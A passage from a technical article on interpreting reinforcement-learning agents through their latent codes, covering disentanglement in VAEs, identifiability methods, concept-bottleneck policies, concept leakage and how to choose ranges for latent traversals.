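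The preference disappears when two factors affect the picture equally. If the ball and the paddle both had weight 1, the smallest error would be 2s for either code. The paper tested this with a linear encoder and decoder on two-factor data. With equal scales, the mean score was 0.51 and the axes pointed in different directions after each restart. Stretching one factor by 1.2 raised the score to 0.76, and stretching by 1.5 raised it to 0.98.

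Equal effects are common in games. A round ball that travels as far vertically as horizontally changes the picture by about the same amount in both directions, so this mechanism does little to align the axes with horizontal and vertical. The same problem arises with two identical opponents. The mechanism also responds only to effects on the picture, so in the uneven example above it would favour (b, p) over (u, v) even though the policy depends only on v.

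### How an agent's behaviour correlates the factors

So far the ball and paddle have been independent, but in recordings of an agent that plays well they are usually close together. Similarly, a competent driver slows down near obstacles, so few frames show high speed near one. The encoder therefore learns from data shaped by the same behaviour that an inspector wants to understand.

Suppose the correlation between b and p is 0.9, with each still a standard normal. The rotated variables u and v are still independent, with variances 1.9 and 0.1, so dividing each by its standard deviation gives two independent standard normals, which match the prior exactly. If we ignore the encoder's noise, the code (b, p) has a KL divergence from the prior of −0.5·ln(1 − 0.9²), or 0.83 nats. In a β-VAE with β = 4, that mismatch adds 3.3 nats to the loss.

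*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) proves that if the true factors are correlated and the prior treats the dimensions as independent, only an entangled code can give the data the highest attainable likelihood. In that case, the ordinary objective is biased against disentanglement, and a readable code depends on other pressures, such as the diagonal posterior, being strong enough to overcome that bias.

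For someone inspecting a policy, losing a dimension may be a worse problem than entanglement. After rescaling, a unit step in the shared position u changes the picture 19 times as much as a unit step in the gap v, because a good player leaves little variation in the gap. The better the agent plays, the smaller that variation becomes. Burgess and colleagues found that a model with limited capacity first encodes what most improves pixel accuracy. Such a model would keep u and might let v collapse. It would then draw the ball and paddle together in every frame, with small errors, and lose the only quantity this policy uses.

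Labeling the factors does not remove the conflict if training still requires the parts of the code to be independent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that independent parts cannot encode correlated factors, even with full supervision. It proposes conditional independence instead, which allows the parts to be correlated across the dataset as long as the factors account for the correlation. Codes trained this way remained robust when the correlation changed. Someone inspecting a policy needs this robustness when she moves a ball away from a paddle that normally follows it.

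Recordings of random play, like DARLA's, avoid much of the correlation but rarely include the states that a skilled player reaches. If the encoder and policy train together, the correlation grows as the agent improves, so a dimension that tracked the ball early in training could gradually come to track the shared position instead.

### Ways to make the code identifiable

Latent variables are identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine them up to harmless changes, such as reordering or rescaling. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) groups the ways of achieving this into two strategies: adding structure to the distribution of the latent variables, or limiting what the decoder can compute.

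Weak labels belong to the first strategy. They may indicate, for example, that two frames share the value of a factor, without giving that value. If two frames have the ball in the same place and the paddle in different places, only p changes in the code (b, p), whereas both u and v change in the rotated code. A designer who can reset a simulator to chosen states can easily produce such pairs. They would be hard to get from recordings of a robot or a car, since two moments rarely differ in only one respect. Training each dimension on a named concept requires more labelling and produces a different kind of bottleneck.

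An agent's actions provide another clue, because they move only some things. In the game, an action shifts the paddle but not the ball. Yang and colleagues built this into their decoder by adding each action component to one latent dimension. With a single component, the rotated code would no longer fit, because moving the paddle shifts both u and v. But a code with dimensions p − b and b would fit, because the action shifts p − b just as it shifts p. When the paddle usually follows the ball, p − b is also nearly independent of b, so the prior would favour this code. Actions therefore reveal that the agent controls the paddle, but not whether a dimension measures the paddle's position on its own or relative to the ball.

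Data recorded over time helps separate the latent variables if they change in distinguishable ways. The usual theorems require each variable's next value to have its own randomness given the current state, and the pattern of that randomness must vary enough with time, an action or some other observed quantity. If the agent always takes the same action in the same state, its actions add no variation beyond the state's. Exploratory actions add some, so recordings from training may be more useful than recordings of the finished policy.

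The additive decoder of Lachapelle and colleagues follows the second strategy. It splits the code into blocks, draws a separate picture from each, and adds the pictures:

x = f₁(b) + f₂(p).

An additive decoder draws a separate picture from each block of latents and adds the pictures together. It cannot reconstruct the images from the rotated code, because the ball's position is (u + v)/√2, and no picture drawn from u plus another drawn from v can place the ball correctly for every combination of the two. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that if the true images are additive and an additive decoder reconstructs them perfectly, the learned blocks match the true ones, up to their order and an invertible transformation of the values within each block. The guarantee holds even when the factors are correlated, which makes it unusually suitable for agents.

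The test used small images of two moving balls, with ten random starts per condition. The score, out of 100, measures how well the learned blocks predict the true ones.

| Images | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Balls move vertically; never both in the upper half | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| Balls move in two dimensions, independently | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Balls move in two dimensions, with dependence | 78.1 | 99.9 |

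Both kinds of decoder had very small reconstruction errors, so comparing those errors would not have revealed the difference. In the first condition, the additive decoder could also draw both balls in the upper half, a combination absent from training. The theory predicts this, because a decoder that has learned each ball separately can combine them freely. In the paddle game, such a decoder could correctly draw the ball and paddle at opposite edges, but that would not show whether the policy responds sensibly to the same code.

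The guarantee rests on demanding assumptions. No object may hide another, because the image would then no longer be a sum, and no two objects may look identical. The code must have the true number of dimensions. The observed combinations of factors must form a connected region with a density, which rules out discrete factors. The image must also depend on the factors in a sufficiently nonlinear way. An agent whose paddle follows the ball imperfectly produces a connected band of positions, which meets the condition on the region. If the paddle matched the ball exactly, the band would shrink to a line and the guarantee would no longer hold. Breakout violates the assumptions because each brick is either present or gone, and camera images of traffic violate them because cars hide one another. Even when every assumption holds, a block that contains a ball's horizontal and vertical positions may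 still mix them.

### World models that recover the state up to a rotation

Some recent world models have no decoder. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains an encoder so that the code of one observation predicts the code of the next, with an added constraint that stops all codes from becoming the same. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, start from a theorem that Klindt and colleagues published the same year about a JEPA called LeJEPA. It assumes that the true latent variables are independent standard normals and that each moves by the same rule,

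z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η,

where z′ is the next value, η is fresh standard-normal noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. If training also forces the code to be standard normal, and prediction is as good as it can be, the code equals the true variables up to a rotation, possibly with reflections. That is a strong result about information, since nothing is lost. But it leaves exactly the ambiguity between (b, p) and (u, v).

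DSReg chooses among the rotations based on which parts of the observation each dimension affects. Suppose that over many games the ball affects 2,000 pixels and the paddle affects 100 others. The code (b, p) then has 2,100 links between dimensions and pixels, while (u, v) has 4,200, because u and v each affect all 2,100 pixels. DSReg estimates the links with local regressions and searches for the rotation with the fewest. In practice it minimises the total strength of the links, which is easier to optimise than their number.

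Zheng and colleagues prove that exactly minimising the number recovers each variable up to order and sign, provided that no two variables affect the same set of observed values and that their effects do not cancel. The sets may overlap, and one may contain another. With raw pixels, however, a ball's horizontal and vertical positions would probably fail the first condition, because both affect every pixel the ball can cover. In tests where two variables affected identical sets, DSReg recovered the pair but could not separate the two.

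On encoders trained from images, DSReg did nearly as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. PCA and two other methods that use only the codes left the variables mixed, as the theory predicts. The gains were smaller on dSprites, where the encoder only partly met the assumption that it recovers the variables up to a rotation. All the tests used simulated or rendered scenes, and Zheng and colleagues name the lack of tests on a physical robot as the clearest limitation.

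DSReg is convenient for reading a policy because it works after training. An inspector could rotate the code, vary one of the new dimensions, rotate the result back and pass it to the unchanged policy, but would still need to train a decoder to see pictures. The method's weak point is its premise, since a paddle that follows the ball is not independent of it, and two objects in a game seldom move by the same random rule.

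Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, use time and control inputs instead. They start from a frozen diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and train a small network to map the model's internal representation of a video frame to a short code. The training contrasts frames from matching and non-matching times or contexts. Under certain assumptions, each dimension of the code corresponds to one state variable, up to order and an invertible rescaling.

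These assumptions include the ones about time described above. The diffusion representation must also preserve the whole state, and the next state must depend only on the current state and the control input. A representation of a single frame of the paddle game cannot preserve the whole state, because the frame does not show which way the ball is moving. Using several frames as input could fix that. Sandilya and colleagues report near-perfect recovery of blocks of state variables in simulated physical and robotic systems. With a simulated two-legged robot, the learned dynamics also predicted the direction and timing of responses to control changes held out from training. Recovering blocks is a weaker result than finding one meaning per dimension, and Sandilya and colleagues warn that the method may yield mixtures or blocks when the assumptions hold only approximately.

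In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied how far current agents are from these conditions. They trained three kinds of world model, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. LeWM is a JEPA, and the other two also learn from reward. They tested whether the code each model predicted several steps ahead matched the code its encoder gave for what actually happened. A rotated code could pass this test perfectly, so passing it is much easier than giving each dimension a single meaning.

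None of the models passed. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions were very inaccurate. In the pole task with image inputs, predictions from all three models diverged from the true trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained separate networks to read the physical state from the codes, and compared their errors with those of networks trained on shuffled targets. In most conditions, position errors were at most 7% of that baseline. Velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22% and were clearly higher for models trained on images than for models given the true state. Rotating a code cannot recover velocity information that the encoder failed to capture.

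## Bottlenecks made of named or discrete concepts

The methods so far learn an unlabelled code and name its dimensions afterwards. To build a concept bottleneck, people first list properties such as "the ball is in the left half", then label observations with them and train one dimension to predict each property. The labels determine the choice between a code and its rotation, which observations alone cannot do.

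The policy then has two parts. A network g predicts the concepts from the observation s, and a second network f turns those predictions into an action:

π(s) = f(g(s)).

Because f receives only the concept predictions, a person can overwrite one, keep the others, run f again and compare the two actions. This replaces the latent traversal and needs no decoder, because each dimension had a name before training. A yes/no concept has only two settings to compare.

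The choice of concepts limits what the agent can do. Suppose the policy in the paddle game receives only two concepts, "ball in the left half" and "paddle in the left half". In one frame the ball is at −1 and the paddle at −0.5, so the paddle should move left. In another the positions are swapped, so it should move right. Both concepts are true in both frames, so the policy has to give the same action for each. A single concept, "ball to the left of the paddle", would distinguish the two frames.

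### Choosing the concepts

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that agents often need relations between objects, whereas most earlier concept bottlenecks described single objects in photographs. Their agent, SCoBot, first lists the objects in each frame with properties such as position, size and colour. It then uses fixed formulas to compute relations between the objects, including distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from the results, and a last step converts that network into a decision tree whose rules a person can follow one at a time.

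On nine Atari games, guided SCoBots scored about as well as networks that play from images, or better. "Guided" means that a person first removed irrelevant concepts or added rewards based on the relevant ones. The SCoBots also had an advantage over the image networks because they received object descriptions from OCAtari, which reads positions from the game's memory. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well such an agent would play if it had to recognise the objects itself.

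Delfosse and colleagues found a previously unnoticed fault in the Pong agents, which learn to position their own paddle using the height of the opponent's paddle. The opponent's paddle always follows the ball, so its height is a good substitute for the ball's height. An importance map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affect the action, had looked sensible for an ordinary network. But the same network failed even to catch the ball when the opponent was invisible and still playing.

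With a SCoBot, a person can find the opponent's position in the tree's rules and remove it from the distance relation, so that the agent has to learn from the ball instead. This corrected the problem. However, removing a concept and retraining is a different experiment from overwriting the concept. Retraining showed that an agent can play Pong without the opponent's position, while the evidence about what the first agent did comes from the tree and the invisible opponent. The concept was named correctly, but the policy used it for the wrong purpose.

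Picking concepts by hand becomes impractical when there are hundreds of candidates. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate the choice. They first train a policy without concepts and estimate its Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Two states are far apart if some action has very different Q-values in them. If a set of concepts has the same values in both, a policy that receives only those concepts cannot tell them apart. The abstraction error ε is the largest gap in Q-values between any two states that the concepts fail to separate, and it limits how much reward the concepts can cost:

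V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)².

Here V* is the expected discounted reward of the best policy, and V_c is that of the best policy restricted to the chosen concepts. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no policy can collect more than 100 in discounted reward, yet the bound allows a loss of 200 when ε is 0.01. It guarantees a loss of at most 10 only if ε is 0.0005 or less.

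The selection algorithm, DRS, searches a bank of yes/no concepts for the k that leave the smallest gaps. Raman and colleagues prove that it finds the set with the lowest possible ε. The proof assumes perfect concept predictors and exact Q-values (errors of up to δ in the Q-values can raise ε by 4δ). It also requires the search to separate pairs of states strictly in order of their gap. In their experiments, the researchers drop this constraint, which had lowered performance in CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart. They instead require the concepts to separate at least 75% of the pairs of states in which the original policy acts differently. The theorem does not cover this version, so the support for it is experimental.

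DRS earned the most reward in four of five environments when using perfect predictors and a quarter of the concept bank. Its lead over the next-best selection rule ranged from 5% in Boxing to 159% in CartPole, but it did poorly in Pong. In MiniGrid, where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, DRS consistently chose concepts for the direction the agent faces, which two simpler rules left out.

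Raman and colleagues also simulated a person who corrects some of the concept predictions while the agent runs. In CartPole, correcting a random half of them raised the DRS agent's reward by 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. Overwriting concepts can therefore improve an agent as well as test it, though here a person would have to correct many predictions for a moderate gain.

### The cost of labels

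Earlier concept policies trained both parts at once by minimising

L = L_RL + λ·L_C,

where L_RL is the reinforcement-learning loss, L_C the error in the predicted concepts and λ a weight. This needs a label for every state the agent visits in training, often millions of them. A simulator can sometimes supply the labels from its own code. For a car on a real road, somebody has to write them.

*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of labels needed by alternating between training g and training f. The current policy plays and collects unlabelled states, people label a few of them, and g trains on those labels. Then g stays frozen while f learns from reward, and the improved policy collects the next batch. If all the labels came from the start of training, they would cover only the states that an untrained policy reaches, the same weakness as in a VAE trained on random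 play.

LICORICE takes two further steps to make each label more informative. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so it keeps only a random selection of frames. It also trains several copies of the concept network and selects the frames on which they disagree most for labeling. For example, if three of five copies predicted "left" and two predicted "right", the disagreement would be 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, and that frame would be labeled before one on which all five agreed.

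Ye and colleagues report that at most 500 labels were enough in three simple environments, and at most 5,000 in Boxing and Pong, with no loss of reward. Each environment had between 4 and 12 concepts. The labels came from the simulator or the memory of the Atari games, so they were more reliable than a tired person's labels would be. Labelling by the vision-language model GPT-4o worked in some environments but not in others.

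### Concepts without labels

Clustering avoids the need for labels. In *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026), an ordinary agent first learns to play Go on a 7×7 board. Its encoder is then frozen and turns each position into a vector of 128 numbers, and k-means clustering sorts these vectors into 64 groups. A new policy learns to play from the group number alone, so the bottleneck passes at most six bits per position.

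The groups are identified only by number, and the grouping itself is unstable. Pravetz repeated the clustering from different random starts and measured an agreement of 0.214 on the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The index compares only which positions are grouped together, so renumbering the groups cannot lower it, although Pravetz attributes much of the disagreement to arbitrary numbering. Pravetz also cites a second measure, based on shared information, that gave 0.587. Someone who worked out what group 16 meant would probably have to start again after another run.

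*Escaping Local Views* takes a softer approach. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, train teams of agents for battles in the video game StarCraft II, where each unit is an agent with a limited view. Their system, ELV, condenses an agent's history h into 16 concept slots. For each slot it computes a vector c⁺ for "present", a vector c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

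c = p·c⁺(h) + (1 − p)·c⁻(h).

The agent scores its possible actions from the slots. A decoder must also reconstruct the agent's observation from them, which ties them to things in the game. Although this bottleneck is structured, it isn't narrow, because the slots hold 256 numbers in total (16 each), while the history they summarise has only 64.

To name the slots, Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each one affected the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as a particular enemy or the agent's own state. They then assigned each part a different slot, choosing the assignment with the greatest total effect. This named eleven slots. The procedure assigns each part a single slot even if several slots share the information about it, and it doesn't check whether that slot also carries other information.

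### Frequent concepts and important ones

When concepts lack reliable names, interpreting a policy depends more on overriding them and checking whether its actions change. Pravetz took 500 Go positions and replaced the concept in each with five alternatives in turn, for 2,500 overrides. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of them. In half of the positions, at least four of the five alternatives changed the move. In others, the choice hardly depended on the concept, perhaps because few moves were available.

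The concepts cause the agent's moves by design, because the policy has no other description of the board. Pravetz takes this result as proof of that causal link, but the useful part is how often two concepts lead to different moves.

The ablations are more informative. Pravetz replaced the agent's move with a random legal one whenever a given concept came up, and counted the agent's wins over 500 games against the Go program GnuGo. The unaltered agent won every game.

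| Concept | Share of positions | Win rate after ablation | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% | 9.4 |
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% | 48.2 |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% | 9.4 |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% | 7.2 |

C47 comes up more than twice as often as C16, but random moves there hurt performance only a fifth as much. Random moves during C29 do exactly as much harm as during C47, though C29 comes up a fifth as often. Someone who studied the most active concepts first would therefore start with one that matters little relative to how often it comes up. The paddle game would show the same pattern if the ball spent most of its time far from the paddle, because any move is harmless then and the few frames just before the ball lands decide the point.

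These effect sizes warrant caution. The paper describes 51.8% as near the level of a random agent, but its own random agent won only 3.5% of games. It also reports three concepts whose ablation raised the win rate, which is hard to reconcile with a starting rate of 100%. GnuGo was also a weak test on such a small board, so a high win rate is poor evidence that the concepts capture strategy. One of Pravetz's other agents treated every position as the same concept, always gave the same response, and still won 98% of its games.

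The same method failed on Breakout. The original agent earned 15.1 points per life, and the version with 64 concepts earned 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz explains that the right move depends on where the ball is heading, while the clusters group frames that look alike to the encoder. Sixty-four concepts, or six bits, would be plenty to choose among Breakout's few actions, but k-means groups frames without regard to whether they call for the same action, which is the main criterion in DRS.

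### Forcing a concept on or off

Sun and colleagues tested ELV by fixing one slot's p at 0 or 1 throughout a battle of three units against five. They ran each setting for 10 episodes, and the unaltered team won all its battles. The results shown here are for six of the eleven slots.

| Slot and assigned name | Win rate, p = 0 | Win rate, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C9, enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| C11, own state | 0.00 | 0.60 |
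| C14, movement direction | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| C2, enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C4, last action | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| C6, teammate 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Ten episodes are too few for small differences to be meaningful. A team that wins 90% of its battles in the long run would win ten in a row about a third of the time, so C6 may have no effect. But the policy clearly depends on C9 and C11, which have the zeros, because a team with an even chance in each battle would lose all ten only about once in a thousand tries.

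It is harder to say what the agent depends on the slots for. Keeping C2, a slot for an enemy, off was disastrous, but so was keeping it on. Sun and colleagues conclude that the agent needs to switch the slot on and off as the battle changes. In one episode they followed, C2's activation fell as enemy 1 moved away, rose when the enemy came near, and dropped sharply when the enemy died.

The same episode suggests another explanation. If p stays at 1 after enemy 1 has died, the agent receives "enemy 1 present" together with a history in which that enemy is gone. If p stays at 0 while the enemy attacks, the agent receives "enemy 1 absent" together with evidence that it is there. Training would have included few or no such combinations, so the team may lose because its inputs contradict each other, whatever the slot means. Replacing p with values recorded at other moments of real battles would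 keep the slot within its usual range, though it could still conflict with the rest of the input. Replacing p with its average would test whether its changes matter without setting it to either extreme.

Forcing C2 can also change the influence of the other fifteen slots, because ELV combines the slots of all the agents into a shared context that determines each slot's weight. Fixing p does not fix the contents of C2's slot, since c⁺ and c⁻ both depend on the history. At p = 1 the policy still receives c⁺(h), 16 numbers that may encode the enemy's position, its health, or something unrelated to the enemy.

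Prism's overrides avoid part of this problem. Every replacement is one of the 64 concepts the policy was trained on, and it is the policy's only input, so it cannot conflict with another. The replacement can still be wrong for the current board position, and the moves that follow may lead to positions the agent has never encountered.

### When a concept carries more than its name

Leakage is information in a concept dimension beyond the concept it is named after, and labels don't prevent it. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training a dimension to predict a concept requires it to contain that concept but doesn't limit what else it contains. Even a dimension that encoded the whole image would meet that requirement.

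A small change to the paddle game shows how this happens. The policy receives the paddle's exact position p and a score z for the concept "ball is left". The predicted probability of the concept is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a large positive score means yes and a large negative one means no. Suppose the encoder learns

z = 10 − b when the ball is on the left, and z = −10 − b when it is on the right.

For a ball at −0.5 the score is 10.5, and for a ball at −1.5 it is 11.5. Both give a probability above 0.9999, so the concept prediction is nearly perfect and a person reads "ball is left: yes" in each case. But the policy can recover the ball's exact position from the score as b = 10 − z and play as well as before. When the paddle is at −1, the policy moves it right at 0.905 of full speed for the first ball and left at the same speed for the second. The concept has the same value in both frames, so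 it explains neither action.

Leakage also makes overriding a concept unreliable. A score has no obvious value for "no", so according to Almudévar and colleagues the usual practice is to set it to the 5th percentile of the scores seen in the data, and to the 95th for "yes". In this example the 5th percentile is −11.645, which the policy decodes as a ball at 1.645, far to the right. Take a frame with the ball at 0.5 and the paddle at 1, where the concept is already "no" and the paddle is moving left at 0.905. Setting the concept to "no" again should change nothing, but the paddle reverses and moves right at 0.959, because the policy now decodes the ball at 1.645.

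When g and f train together, reward encourages this kind of code, since the exact position helps the agent play. LICORICE removes that incentive by training g on labels alone. Some leakage can remain, because a network's score for "left" often rises smoothly as the ball moves away from the centre, and f can use that. Raman and colleagues also train their predictors separately, but pass the raw scores to the policy without rounding them, to preserve information. Some of that information may go beyond what the concept's name covers.

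The remedy that Almudévar and colleagues propose is an information bottleneck on each dimension. It penalises everything the dimension reveals about the observation once the concept is known. For a yes/no concept, the encoder outputs a mean μ and adds noise with standard deviation 1, and the penalty is

0.5(μ − 3)² when the label is yes, and 0.5(μ + 3)² when it is no.

A weight γ, unrelated to the discount factor, sets the penalty's strength. The formula resembles the VAE's penalty for departing from the prior, except that each value of the concept has its own target. Under a strong penalty, every ball on the left gets a mean close to 3, and the noise hides the little variation that remains. A person who wants to set the concept to "yes" also knows which number to use.

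The tests used image classification and involved no agent. Leakage here is the proportion by which the code reduces uncertainty about relevant but unlabelled properties, beyond what the concepts explain.

| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strongest penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
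| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two rows, the task was to name an object's shape, which was not among the concepts. The ordinary model still got almost every answer right, so nearly all of its accuracy came from leakage. The penalty blocked the leakage, and accuracy collapsed. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy by about three points and removed hardly any leakage. Accuracy at predicting the concepts barely changed on any of the photographs.

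A low leakage score can be misleading. With a weaker penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage fell to 2.5%, but the model still named every shape correctly. The score covered the colours of the floor and walls but not the shape, which still passed through and decided the answer.

Almudévar and colleagues regard the lost accuracy as a necessary result of restricting the model to its stated concepts, since the earlier accuracy depended on information that the concepts did not describe. An agent would lose reward. Once the penalty has removed the exact position from "ball is left", the policy in the paddle game has to make the same move for balls at −0.5 and −1.5. With the paddle at −1, that move will be wrong for one of them. Replacing the concept with "ball to the left of the paddle" would restore the right direction in both cases without leakage.

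## Varying one dimension and decoding the result into images

The analyst names an unlabelled dimension by looking at decoded images, so the name depends on which images she decodes. She chooses which anchors to use and how many, the range of values, the step size, and whether to look at the images themselves or at the differences between them. A poor choice can hide a dimension that the policy relies on.

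### Anchors, steps and difference images

In a long latent code, all zeros is a very unusual anchor for a traversal, even though it is the single most probable point under a standard-normal prior. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) gives the example of 100 latent dimensions, where nearly every random code lies at a distance close to 10 from zero, with a standard deviation below 1. The decoder may therefore never have decoded a code near zero during training. Changing one dimension of an ordinary code keeps it much closer to the typical distance. If the other 99 dimensions have typical values, moving one from 0 to 3 raises the distance only from about 9.95 to 10.39.

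Encoding a real frame avoids this problem but shows a dimension's effect in only one situation. If a dimension has a visible effect only in the one frame in fifty with a bonus object, an analyst who picks anchor frames at random needs 149 of them for a 95% chance of including such a frame. With 20 dimensions and nine values for each, that makes 26,820 pictures. Choosing anchors by situation, for example one with the bonus object and one without, requires fewer pictures.

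The step size matters most where the decoded image changes suddenly. If the ball is on the left at one value of the dimension and on the right at the next, the analyst can decode the value halfway between, keep the half of the interval that contains the change, and repeat. Five repetitions narrow an interval of 0.5 to about 0.016 and let the analyst see whether the ball passes through the middle or jumps.

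Small objects are easier to find in difference images, which subtract the anchor's picture from each altered one. In a frame of 64 by 64 pixels, moving a ball of 2 by 2 pixels to a new place changes eight of the 4,096 pixels, and the difference image shows only those eight. All the difference images must use the same brightness scale, because if the software stretches each one to full contrast, a 1% flicker in the background looks as strong as the ball's movement.

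### Four ways to set the range

Assume that the encoder gives a dimension a posterior standard deviation of 0.1 for every frame, and that its aggregate posterior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The encoder then spreads the frames widely along the dimension and is precise about each one. The analyst could use any of these ranges:

- a fixed range of −3 to 3, as Burgess and colleagues did;
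- the smallest and largest posterior means in the dataset;
- two quantiles of the aggregate posterior, such as the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles, which in a normal distribution lie two standard deviations either side of the mean;
- two posterior standard deviations either side of the anchor.

The table compares them for this dimension and two others, all with the anchor at 0. The narrow dimension has the same posterior standard deviation, 0.1, but an overall spread of only 0.3. The collapsed dimension has a posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every frame.

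| Range | Ordinary dimension | Narrow dimension | Collapsed dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | ±3 | ±3 | ±3 |
| Smallest and largest mean in 10,000 frames | about ±3.8 | about ±1.1 | 0 |
| 2.3rd to 97.7th percentile | ±2 | ±0.6 | ±2 |
| Two posterior standard deviations | ±0.2 | ±0.2 | ±2 |

For the ordinary dimension, the last range is 0.4 wide, a tenth of the quantile range's width of 4. For the collapsed dimension, however, the last range spans ±2, which contains 95% of the prior. An analyst who used the last range would therefore make the smallest changes to the dimensions that carry the most precise information.

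She would also see very little change in the images. As Leeb and colleagues explain, the VAE objective trains the decoder to return the same picture for every code drawn from one frame's posterior. Good training should therefore produce nearly identical pictures over this range, whatever the dimension encodes. The policy is not trained to return the same action for all of these codes. In the paddle game, moving b from −0.2 to 0.2 changes the action from −0.54 to 0.54, while the ball barely shifts in the decoded images.

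The fixed range is instead too wide for the narrow dimension, where a value of 3 is ten standard deviations from the mean. Vemishetty and Arora (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, had this problem with VAEs trained on pictures of single squares, circles and triangles, with no agent, because some dimensions had a standard deviation far below 1. They replaced −3 and 3 with 1.5 times the dimension's smallest and largest values in a batch of 128 images. For a standard-normal dimension, this reaches about 3.8, because the largest of 128 values is typically about 2.5. The method works only if the values lie on both sides of zero. A range of 0.4 to 1.0 would become 0.6 to 1.5, which leaves out the lowest third of the observed range.

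Observed extremes also depend on the amount of data. The largest of 10,000 standard-normal values is typically about 3.8, and the largest of a million is about 4.8, so a longer recording gives a wider traversal of the same dimension. Each end comes from a single frame, which may be corrupted. Quantiles change much less with recording length or a single bad frame.

With quantiles, the analyst still has to choose between sampled codes and posterior means, and the sensible choice is whichever the policy receives. Samples from the collapsed dimension spread over ±2, but its means stay at 0, so a policy that receives the mean only ever receives 0 from that dimension. The choice also matters for the hidden channel described earlier, in which the encoder signals the side of the ball with means of 0.05 and −0.05. Quantiles of the means would keep the traversal within ±0.05, where the policy uses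 the dimension. A step of 0.5 would skip that range and reach values ten times larger than any mean in the data.

### Ranking dimensions before a person looks

Varying each of 32 dimensions from several anchors produces many rows of images to inspect, and simple statistics can put the most promising first. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) did this in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* for classification datasets, with no agent involved. They were looking for shortcuts, which are properties that predict the class in the data but are irrelevant to the task.

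Müller and colleagues trained a β-VAE on each dataset, encoded every example, and ranked the dimensions in two ways. The first ranking scores each dimension by the largest Wasserstein distance between its distributions of values in any two classes. This distance measures how far one distribution's mass has to move to turn it into the other. For the second ranking, they froze the encoder, trained a linear classifier on the code, and added up the absolute weights attached to each dimension. A person then looked at traversals of the top dimensions and judged whether each showed a valid feature or a shortcut.

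| Dataset | Shortcut | Rank by distance | Rank by weights | Dimensions in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (digits) | colour | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| COVID-19 (chest X-rays) | patient's position | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Lemon Quality | zoom level | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Waterbirds | background | 2 | 3 | 32 |
| ASVspoof (speech) | silence at the start | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| CelebA (faces) | gender | 3 | 3 | 32 |

The shortcut was always among the top three dimensions, so Müller and colleagues conclude that a person needs to check only those three. But all six datasets contained a shortcut, so the results do not show how often the method would raise a false alarm on a dataset without one.

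The two rankings have opposite biases with respect to scale, which is a good reason to use both. If an encoder divided all the values of one dimension by ten, the dimension would carry the same information, but its Wasserstein distance would be ten times smaller and the classifier would need a weight ten times larger to make the same prediction. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation first would remove this effect of scale.

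The lemon traversal ran from −3.75 to 3.64, the lowest and highest values in the dataset, and showed the fruit at different distances. Close-ups were associated with the label "bad quality" and distant shots with "good quality". Müller and colleagues believe they were the first to notice this. Their formula adds the chosen value to the anchor's own value, but the caption to the lemon images describes replacing the anchor's value with the chosen one, which is a different traversal. For a lemon encoded at 3, adding 3.64 gives 6.64, far outside the dataset's range.

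In the X-rays, the patient's position changed together with the appearance of the lungs, so the dimension mixed a shortcut with a valid feature. A person could still recognise the position. To check the name given to a dimension, Müller and colleagues also suggest finding the real images that score lowest and highest on it. This is useful because it tests the encoder on real data, which decoded images do not.

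An analyst could apply the same ranking to an agent by using its actions as the classes, which would show which dimensions differ between frames where the agent moves left and frames where it moves right. But the Pong agents that Delfosse and colleagues studied faced an opponent whose paddle follows the ball, so dimensions that encode either the ball or that paddle would score well, whichever one the policy used. To find out which one it used, the analyst has to change the latent code and record the agent's action. Software can also do this automatically for every dimension.

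### A cube on the table or in the gripper

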